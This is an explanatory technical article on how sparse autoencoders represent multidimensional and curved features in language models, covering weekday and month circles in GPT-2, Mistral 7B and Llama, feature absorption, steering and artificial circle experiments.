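# How sparse autoencoders handle multidimensional and nonlinear structure

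## What a sparse autoencoder assumes about a network's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. An SAE describes a network's activity at one point in its computation as a sum of directions from a fixed set, with only a few present at a time, each to some degree. Many concepts fit this description well, but some don't. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle and people's ages lie along a bent curve, and neither shape is a direction. An SAE's equations largely determine how it handles such shapes.

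### Activations, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. A feature is a variable that the network represents in this vector, such as the language of the text or the day of the week under discussion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained early sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small model whose activations have 512 entries.

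A single entry of the activation vector rarely matches a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. If this is right, researchers should look for features in directions rather than in single neurons, and expect to find more of these directions than there are dimensions.

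An SAE automates the search. Given an activation $x$, it computes a list of latent values $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each entry of $z$ is one latent, and each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction $d_i$. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

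$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstruction, $S$ penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Training uses no labels, so nobody specifies which features the SAE should find. Researchers choose the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

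SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early designs combine ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty on the sum of the latent values. The penalty also shrinks latents that should be active, which harms reconstruction. TopK, used by Gao and colleagues, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) brought JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU zeroes any latent below a threshold learned for that latent, and the training penalises the number of active latents directly. An SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per activation.

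### The linear representation hypothesis

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) describes as historically having two parts: every feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and an activation is a sparse sum of such features. In symbols, $x = \sum_i f_i v_i$, where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, each $f_i$ is a single number, and most $f_i$ are zero on any given token.

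The decoder equation has this form. Each latent contributes $z_i d_i$, and $d_i$ is fixed after training, so the latent can vary only in strength. It can represent how much of something is present, but not which of a range of values it takes. This matches the one-dimensional part of the hypothesis, and the sparsity constraint matches the other part. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presents the SAE as the tool that the hypothesis suggests. Latent values also cannot be negative, so each latent covers a ray rather than a full line.

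The encoder adds further assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, point out that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK latents compete with one another, which allows more flexible regions. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every activation, which is a poor fit for a network where some concepts need one dimension and others need five. They conclude that two SAE designs with similar error can reveal different concepts.

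The word "linear" has caused some confusion here. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that features combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling. He regards the second as much the deeper of the two. A circle can satisfy it: each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, a longer vector along the ray means a stronger presence of the same value, and a change of value is a rotation. Engels and colleagues accept this use of the word. Their revised hypothesis, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, also adopt, replaces each direction with a small subspace:

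$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a short vector of $d_i$ numbers, and the columns of $V_i$ span feature $i$'s subspace. Setting every $d_i$ to 1 gives the original hypothesis. So a sparse sum may be a good model of a network even where single directions are not. In that case, an SAE has the right overall form, but its one-dimensional units are too small.

### Flat, curved and magnitude-coded features

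A feature with several dimensions may fill a flat subspace. Engels and colleagues suggest the example of the latitude and longitude of place names, which would spread over a region of a plane. It is debatable whether this is one feature. If the two coordinates vary independently, Engels and colleagues treat the plane as two one-dimensional features that occur together, and an SAE can cover it with two latents per axis, one for each direction.

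The values of a feature manifold, by contrast, occupy only a thin curved set inside the subspace. For example, Engels and colleagues found days of the week arranged in a circle, whose points are $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The angle $\theta$ alone determines a point's position on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The smallest flat subspace that contains the circle is a plane, so the ambient dimension is 2. A curve can also wind through many more dimensions while its intrinsic dimension stays at 1, as a helix does in three. Olah suspects that networks use such extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart. If so, a neat circle in the two leading dimensions would be only part of the representation, and the apparent noise around it might matter.

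In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", because activations appear to lie on curved, low-dimensional structures, but whether these meet the strict mathematical definition is an open problem.

Features encoded by magnitude don't fit in any small subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different scale, so any one direction contains information about several positions. Scaling such a vector changes its meaning, so these features also don't meet Olah's looser notion of linearity.

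### Preserving a shape and having a unit for it

An SAE can reproduce a circle accurately without containing anything recognisable as a circle. Suppose an SAE has four latents pointing right, left, up and down in the plane of the circle. With ReLU and no biases, at angle $\theta$ the right-pointing latent takes the value $\cos\theta$ where that is positive, the left-pointing one takes $-\cos\theta$ where that is positive, and the vertical pair does the same with $\sin\theta$. The reconstruction is exact, and two latents are active at almost every point.

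Suppose instead that the SAE has 24 latents with evenly spaced directions, and that TopK allows only one to fire. The latent whose direction is closest to the activation fires, so each latent covers 15 degrees of arc. The mean squared error is about 0.6 per cent of the squared length of the activation. The SAE again preserves the circle, this time as a chain of 24 short pieces.

The four-latent solution is an example of subspace capture, in which a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. The 24-latent solution is an example of tiling, in which many latents each cover a limited region. Neither solution has a single latent for the circle, so to see its shape an interpreter must find all four or all 24 latents and decode them together. The 24 are harder to find because no two of them ever fire on the same token. Unfortunately, the sparsity term favours tiling, because the penalty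 is smaller for one active latent than for two.

Whether the reconstruction preserves the shape is therefore a separate question from whether some readable unit of the SAE, either a latent or an identifiable group of latents, corresponds to it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that good reconstruction must preserve geometry, so the only remaining question is whether the SAE organises that geometry usefully. This seems right for a near-perfect reconstruction. But the loss averages over everything in the activation, so a shape that accounts for little of the variance could be badly distorted while the total error stays low. Reconstruction errors in practice are also not negligible. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

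Low reconstruction error also doesn't imply interpretable latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly but be useless for interpretation, because it would keep a separate latent for every point in the space.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, which is unrelated to curvature, can also make latents hard to read. Bricken and colleagues gave this name to their observation that a concept with one latent in a small SAE often has several in a larger one. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

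This kind of splitting can be harmless, even informative, because each new latent marks a real distinction. On a continuous feature, however, splitting has no natural stopping point. An arc of 15 degrees can become two arcs of 7.5 degrees, and the boundary between them need not mark a real distinction.

Feature absorption is more troublesome. It arises where one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reproduced it with four artificial features, each a fixed direction in a 50-dimensional space, and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 combined both directions. Reconstruction stayed perfect,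 with one active latent instead of two when both features were present.

The same thing happens in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One latent appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for that particular word does. The "short" latent's direction has about a fifth as much of the starts-with-S component as the first latent's direction, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that component. Removing the component from the "short" latent eliminated the latent's effect on the model's spelling answer. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

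In the toy experiment, every feature was one-dimensional and sparse, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, but the SAE still failed to give each feature its own latent. A latent that doesn't correspond cleanly to one feature is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a network uses a curved representation.

### Reading and steering through single latents

Bricken and colleagues hoped a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for a particular feature and change its behaviour predictably. Both uses rely on one latent corresponding to one feature. A monitor based on the starts-with-S latent will miss "short", and one based on a single latent from a tiled circle will miss most of the circle.

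SAEs have mixed results on large benchmarks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines. In one, which covered 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, classifiers trained on SAE latents did not beat classifiers trained on the activations themselves. In the other, prompting and finetuning both beat SAE-based steering. Peng and colleagues still think SAEs are valuable for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. None of this work shows that geometry caused the failures.

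There is still a clear way that geometry could interfere with steering. To steer with a latent, one usually clamps it to a chosen value and lets the model continue from the edited activation. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each with its own latent. If the activation is at Friday and we clamp the Tuesday latent to 1, the sum of the two vectors has a length of only 0.45 and points midway between Wednesday and Thursday. Switching off the Friday latent in the same step fixes this, but only someone who knows that the two latents belong to one feature would know to do it. Bhalla and colleagues likewise suggest that steering with single latents is often brittle because the edit pushes the activation off the manifold.

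Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what happens when an activation leaves the manifold. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability shifted from each day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and in some cases, near the midpoint, unrelated tokens became more probable than any day.

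How much the curve matters varies from feature to feature. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's unedited output distributions for each pair of answers, and compared it with the distance between the activations. For weekdays, output distance had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve and 0.89 with straight-line distance. For ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. These paths ran between averaged activations rather than along SAE latents, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about latents. However, clamping a single latent at increasing values also moves an activation in a straight line.

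## Days and months as circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues made the weekday circle a standard example when they used SAEs to search two language models for features that need more than one dimension. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. They also tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions about dates. A cluster of SAE latents represented each circle, and no single latent did so alone.

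### What makes a feature irreducible

Any two one-dimensional features can share a plot, so a shape in a plane does not show that a network has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature breaks down into simpler ones. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a short list of numbers, $f$, to every input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of those numbers splits them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

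$$\text{separable:}\quad p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

$$\text{mixture:}\quad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the feature's values over the inputs where it is active. In a separable feature, such as latitude and longitude, $a$ and $b$ are independent. In a mixture, $b$ is exactly zero for a fraction $w$ of the inputs, and those inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds would form a mixture if each breed had its own direction, since text about poodles would have a nonzero value on the poodle direction and zero on all others. One-dimensional features would describe both examples just as well.

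A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent or places a sizeable part of it along one axis. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature. A point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to at most two values, however the circle is rotated, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no sizeable part of the circle can lie along one axis.

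Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The ε-mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside one narrow band:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

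Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. The vector $v$ and the offset $c$ set the band's orientation and position, and $\epsilon$, here 0.1, sets its relative width. They tried 1,000 rotations of a two-dimensional cloud of points to find $S$, and used gradient descent to search for the band containing the most points to find $M_\epsilon$. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

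The weekday points from GPT-2 had an $S$ of 0.95 bits and an $M_\epsilon$ of 0.475. Both scores are better than those of typical clusters, but an $M_\epsilon$ of 0.475 means that nearly half of the points lie in one thin band. Seven equally common days in tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon would score only about 0.29, because a line can pass through at most two corners. The real points must be less evenly spread than that.

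Irreducible features are the building blocks of what Engels and colleagues call the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. It is the revised sum $x = \sum_i V_i f_i$ from the previous section, with two additions: each $f_i$ is irreducible, and the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, so that unit vectors from two different subspaces never have a dot product above some small $\delta$. One might worry that larger features leave room for far fewer of them. Engels and colleagues prove that an activation space of $d$ dimensions has room for at least

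$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\, e^{\,C d\,\delta^2 / d_{\max}^2}$$

such subspaces, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest feature dimension and $C$ is a constant. The number still grows exponentially with $d$, but the exponent shrinks with the square of $d_{\max}$. Their upper bound is exponentially larger, so the real cost of extra dimensions is unknown. If the lower bound is close to the truth, networks have a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

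### Searching for circles among SAE latents

The search relies on tiling, which the sparsity penalty encourages. An SAE with enough latents should learn many directions in the plane of an irreducible feature, each used for nearby points. Neighbouring directions would then have high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), so grouping latents by similarity should put all the latents for a circle in one group.

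This search works only if the SAE tiles the circle, as with the 24 evenly spaced latents described earlier, where neighbours have a similarity of 0.97. It would miss the four perpendicular latents, which capture the circle far more neatly, because their neighbours have a similarity of zero. It can also fail for tiled features. Bhalla and colleagues later found that decoder similarity did not group the leading latents for days, colours or temperature in Llama 3.1 8B.

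Engels and colleagues first clustered the decoder directions. For GPT-2, they used a public SAE trained by Joseph Bloom on layer 7, with about 25,000 latents, and divided these into 1,000 clusters using spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs on layers 8, 16 and 24, each with 65,536 latents. Spectral clustering was difficult at that size, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave roughly 2,700 clusters at layer 8. The results were very sensitive to the cut-off, as a low one merged the weekday latents into a giant cluster and a high one split them up.

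Next, they reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. They ran text through the SAE, switched off every latent outside the cluster, and ignored tokens where no latent in the cluster fired. This isolates the cluster's contribution to the activation.

Finally, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most, plotted the reconstructions on pairs of these directions, and inspected many of the plots by eye. They also computed both indices for the leading pairs of components in every GPT-2 cluster, averaged each index over those pairs, and ranked the 1,000 clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

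These ranks support the indices but don't show that they can replace a human observer. Engels and colleagues had already identified the three circles by eye, and the clusters ranked above them had no equally clear interpretation. The ranking also depends on how one combines the indices. When Engels and colleagues sorted clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two position numbers, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

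In the Mistral circles, Engels and colleagues found a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and seasons among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which appeared in the plots as the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle. This fits Olah's description of rays in Anthropic's July 2024 update, since rays through a circle form a cone if the circle's plane doesn't contain the origin. With intensity included, the feature takes up three dimensions.

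### Whether the models use the circle

A circle could appear in a model's activations without affecting its answers. To test whether it affects them, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the valid options.

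| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right, so GPT-2 cannot do the task even though it has the circles. The two larger models can do it, but both do badly when the same kind of problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

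The main experiment used activation patching, which overwrites part of an activation and checks whether the answer changes. At the token for the starting day, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to their five leading principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a unit circle. They then moved the activation to another day's place, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average across all prompts:

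$$x^{*} = \bar{x} + W^{\top} P^{+}\big(c(\alpha') - P W \bar{x}\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, $W$ projects onto the five components, $P$ is the probe, $P^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse (the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has), and $c(\alpha')$ is the new day's point on the circle. The edit uses the average activation because the model may hold other copies of the original day, which would counteract the change.

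They tried every other day or month for each prompt, making 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits. They scored each edit by subtracting the model's logit (its raw score for a token) for the new answer from its logit for the original answer, so a lower score means a more effective edit. In early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation, especially for weekdays. It was also usually more effective than replacing all five principal components with those from another prompt. That comparison favours the circle, however, because replacing the five components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the original day may still have been represented there. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token.

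Engels and colleagues also moved the activation off the circle, using a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius. They did this at layer 5 of Mistral 7B and concluded from the model's answers that it encodes the day in the angle. An angle depends on two coordinates, so this is good evidence that both dimensions matter, but weaker evidence that they form a single two-dimensional feature. The answer would also depend on the angle if later layers compared the activation with seven fixed directions and chose the closest match.

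These tests relied on a probe fitted to the task prompts. To test the plane from the SAE, the researchers projected the task activations onto the two components in which the weekday cluster formed a circle at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The projected activations also formed a circle. The researchers then fitted a circular probe within that plane. Edits with this probe at layer 8 gave an average logit difference of -2.01, slightly worse than the ordinary probe's -2.58.

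When Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE's plane did far better, scoring -2.32 against 0.029 for the ordinary probe. A score of 0.029 means the old and new answers were about level. They read this as a hint that the SAE had found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. This seems plausible, because a probe fitted to 49 prompts can fit quirks of those prompts at one layer, while the SAE learned from over a billion tokens. But the result comes from one task in one model, and the labels still determined where each day sat within the SAE's plane.

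### How the models add days

Patching shows that the model can take the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show how the model adds two days to it. Engels and colleagues looked for a representation of the answer at the final token of the Mistral weekday prompts. At layer 25, a regression on the starting day and the duration, each coded separately, explained about 82 per cent of the variance in the activations. Adding a circle for the answer raised this to about 91 per cent. They suggested that the model might compute the answer with trigonometry, as small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do.

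Llama 3.1 8B uses a different mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the circular probing and found a circle at the day or month token in many successive layers. At the final token, however, the model combines the two inputs at layer 18, and the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Between those points, the model uses ordinary addition. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

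Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying part of the activation between prompts. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. They also traced most of the layer's contribution to 28 neurons that the model reuses for weekdays, months, hours and plain numbers.

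They caution that the mechanism may not carry over to other models, so the trigonometric suggestion remains open for Mistral 7B. But their result weakens a natural inference from the patching experiments, because a model can read its input from a circle without moving around that circle to reach the answer.

### What the SAE contributed

The SAE found the weekday plane without weekday labels, and a causal test supported the result, which is a success for an unsupervised method. But the circle did not appear in individual latents. Revealing it took clustering, partial reconstruction, PCA and inspecting many plots. Someone reading the latents one at a time would have seen several detectors for days.

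Bloom reported in a comment on Mendel (2024), *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that even the weekday latents in his GPT-2 SAE tend to fire on several days with different strengths. He could recover the calendar order from the decoder directions alone, but the circle was much clearer in the reconstructions, which also reflect how strongly the latents fire together. Engels and colleagues question whether individual latents are the right units for explaining a model's computation.

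The search found very little else. A co-author of the Engels paper wrote in the same discussion that the team had viewed plots of 500 GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 Mistral clusters, and that only the days and months seemed clearly interesting in Mistral. Grouping latents by how often they fire together, measured by Jaccard similarity, had not produced interesting clusters either. Engels and colleagues offer several possible reasons for finding so few multidimensional features: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist. Their experiments cannot show which of these explanations is right.

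They also acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical: it describes how a feature's values are distributed, but not whether the model uses them together. In an appendix, they consider a definition based on interventions, but it requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. Real features meet the statistical conditions only to a degree, so the cut-off between reducible and irreducible is partly a judgement.

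### Calendar order and superposition

Mendel finds the order of the weekday latents striking. He would not have been surprised if they only pointed in similar directions, as related latents often do. Under the superposition hypothesis, the exact placement of directions is unimportant and any overlap is an unwanted effect of limited space, so the hypothesis does not explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

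Mendel argues that even a perfect SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear description of every latent, would therefore leave something out. Suppose someone used those descriptions to build a new activation space, with the same features active on the same text but in random directions. The new space would lack structure that the original network could use. Providing the decoder matrix would restore that structure, but Mendel doesn't consider this an explanation, because nobody understands what the matrix contains.

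A commenter objected that the correlations between features determine their arrangement up to rotation, so a version of superposition that specifies the correlations could accommodate the circle, but agreed that this concedes most of the point. The usual version of the hypothesis concerns how much a feature overlaps with others in total, not which others it overlaps with, and the calendar order counts against that version.

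Mendel also expects such geometry to be the norm, but only a few circles turned up in thousands of plots. Mendel and others in the discussion note that the search may have been biased towards circles. Researchers already knew about circles from work on modular addition, and they were looking at two-dimensional slices, where circles are easy to recognise and most higher-dimensional shapes are not.

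### One feature or seven

The dispute over whether to call these circles nonlinear was mostly about terminology, since Engels and colleagues accept Olah's broader use of "linear". In Anthropic's update, Olah argues that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features did not combine by addition.

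Olah asks what separates a multidimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. Each ray from the origin through the circle has a fixed meaning, so one could describe the circle as an infinite collection of one-dimensional features. Olah suggests that continuity would favour treating the circle as one object. For instance, if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the days would also have meaning.

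Taken literally, the definition of irreducibility would class seven exact points on a heptagon as a mixture, because if a line through any two of them is taken as one axis, those two points are at zero on the other. The definition therefore does not settle whether the weekday circle is irreducible. Engels and colleagues note that the days and months in their plots form separate clusters with nothing between neighbours, so they tested directly whether the circle is continuous, using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early versions shifted towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next.

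Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, but found them too small to be strong evidence. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

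Other candidates for the space between days did no better. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre instead of around the ring. Weekday activations from tens of thousands of web text excerpts formed seven distinct clusters once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift caused by the preceding text. That shift moves all seven days together and accounted for most of the wide scatter in the original activations.

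Wurgaft and colleagues achieved smooth steering at layer 28, close to the model's output, but when Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign of seven discrete states, with some reservations, because the scores of the weekday tokens account for much of the pattern and researchers do not yet know why activations have such stable regions.

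Tiling the circle looks less like a mistake given this evidence, at least for weekdays. If the network has seven states, an SAE with one clean latent per day would match them well and miss only the calendar order, which lies in the angles between the latents. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet run the same tests on a continuous concept such as colour.

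## Sparse autoencoders trained on artificial circles and spheres

Researchers don't know in advance how many features a language model has, what shape each one takes or how often it occurs, so it is hard to tell why an SAE uses several latents for one feature. With artificial data, they choose all of these properties. Experiments and theory on circles and spheres give reasons why an SAE would keep adding latents to represent a manifold. In some of the experiments, however, SAEs stopped after a few latents, apparently because of how the encoder works.

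### The L1 cost of a circle

Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE whose $N$ decoder directions are unit vectors spaced at an angle $a = 2\pi/N$. Suppose the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ past the first of them, the latent values are

$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(a-\varphi)}{\sin a}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin a}, \qquad z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos(\varphi - a/2)}{\cos(a/2)}$$

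The sum is the L1 cost of the point. It equals 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and is highest midway between two. Averaging over $\varphi$ gives

$$\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \frac{\cos(\varphi - a/2)}{\cos(a/2)}\,d\varphi = \frac{2\tan(a/2)}{a}$$

| Latents | Spacing | Average L1 cost | Cost midway between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 | 1.009 |

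The average total weight can never fall below 1, because unit vectors with a total weight below 1 cannot reach a point at distance 1 from the origin. Adding latents always lowers the average, but by less each time. For large $N$, the excess over 1 is about $3.3/N^2$, so doubling the number of latents removes three-quarters of the excess.

Two latents are active at almost every point in all three cases, so an L0 penalty would be the same for 4 latents as for 24. Tiling lowers the L0 penalty only if the SAE uses one latent at a point instead of two, which introduces some reconstruction error. Tiling lowers an L1 penalty even when reconstruction is exact, because two nearly parallel vectors that add up to a point have a smaller total length than two perpendicular ones.

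Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this circle. With more latents, each one fired on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly, levelling off only after dozens of latents. Michaud and colleagues doubt that dividing the circle into shorter arcs is any better for interpretation.

Adding latents to the circle reduces the loss much less than finding a new feature does. With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 4 latents to 24 reduces the loss by about 0.027 each time the circle appears. A feature with only one value has a loss of 1 if the SAE misses it and $\lambda$ if one latent represents it, so finding it reduces the loss by 0.9 per appearance. By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, using 20 extra latents on the circle reduces the loss more than using them on 20 missing features only if the circle is more than about 670 times as common as each of those features.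 Ratios that large are plausible in text, where a few concepts are very common and most are rare.

### When too few latents can fire

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that tiling is unavoidable if the SAE cannot activate enough latents at once. Suppose a feature's values lie at distance $t$ from the origin in a subspace of $d$ dimensions, at most $k$ latents may fire for it, and the reconstruction must come within $\varepsilon$ of every value. If $k$ is less than $d$, the number of decoder directions $N$ must satisfy

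$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat space, and the part of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that space is a thin band whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. With $N$ directions there are at most $kN^k$ such bands, and together they have to cover all the feature's values. Solving for $N$ gives the bound.

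For a circle with one active latent the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a sphere in eight dimensions, the exponent is 7 with one active latent and 1 with four. With eight active latents the problem disappears, because eight perpendicular directions reconstruct every point exactly. (The theorem allows negative coefficients. ReLU latents would need 16 directions, a positive and a negative one for each dimension.)

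The bound assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere in their subspace. A circle in a plane meets this condition, but a curve that winds through six dimensions does not. One latent per short stretch could cover such a curve, and the number needed would grow only in proportion to $t/\varepsilon$. The bound also applies only when the feature has fewer latents available than dimensions. SAEs for language models often have dozens of active latents per token, so the bound should affect a circle only if other features use nearly all of them.

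Dalili and Mahdavi also tested what happens when too few latents are active. They made each 768-entry activation by adding together four features, chosen from 256 artificial ones with 1 to 16 dimensions, and a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and counted how many latents accounted for 90 per cent of the squared contributions to each feature. With 64 latents active, 4-dimensional features used 8.1 latents on average and 16-dimensional features used 31.8, or about two per dimension. With 32 active, the average barely changed for 4-dimensional features but rose to 646.8 for 16-dimensional ones. The SAE also reconstructed the 16-dimensional features much worse, explaining 47.1 per cent of their variance instead of 92.6 per cent.

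If the dimensions were spread evenly from 1 to 16, four features would have 34 dimensions between them on average, slightly more than the 32 active latents could cover. Two latents per dimension for all 256 features would take about 4,350 latents. The SAE had 4,096, so it had none to spare for finer tiling, and its results aren't evidence that a TopK SAE with enough active latents tends to learn a neat basis.

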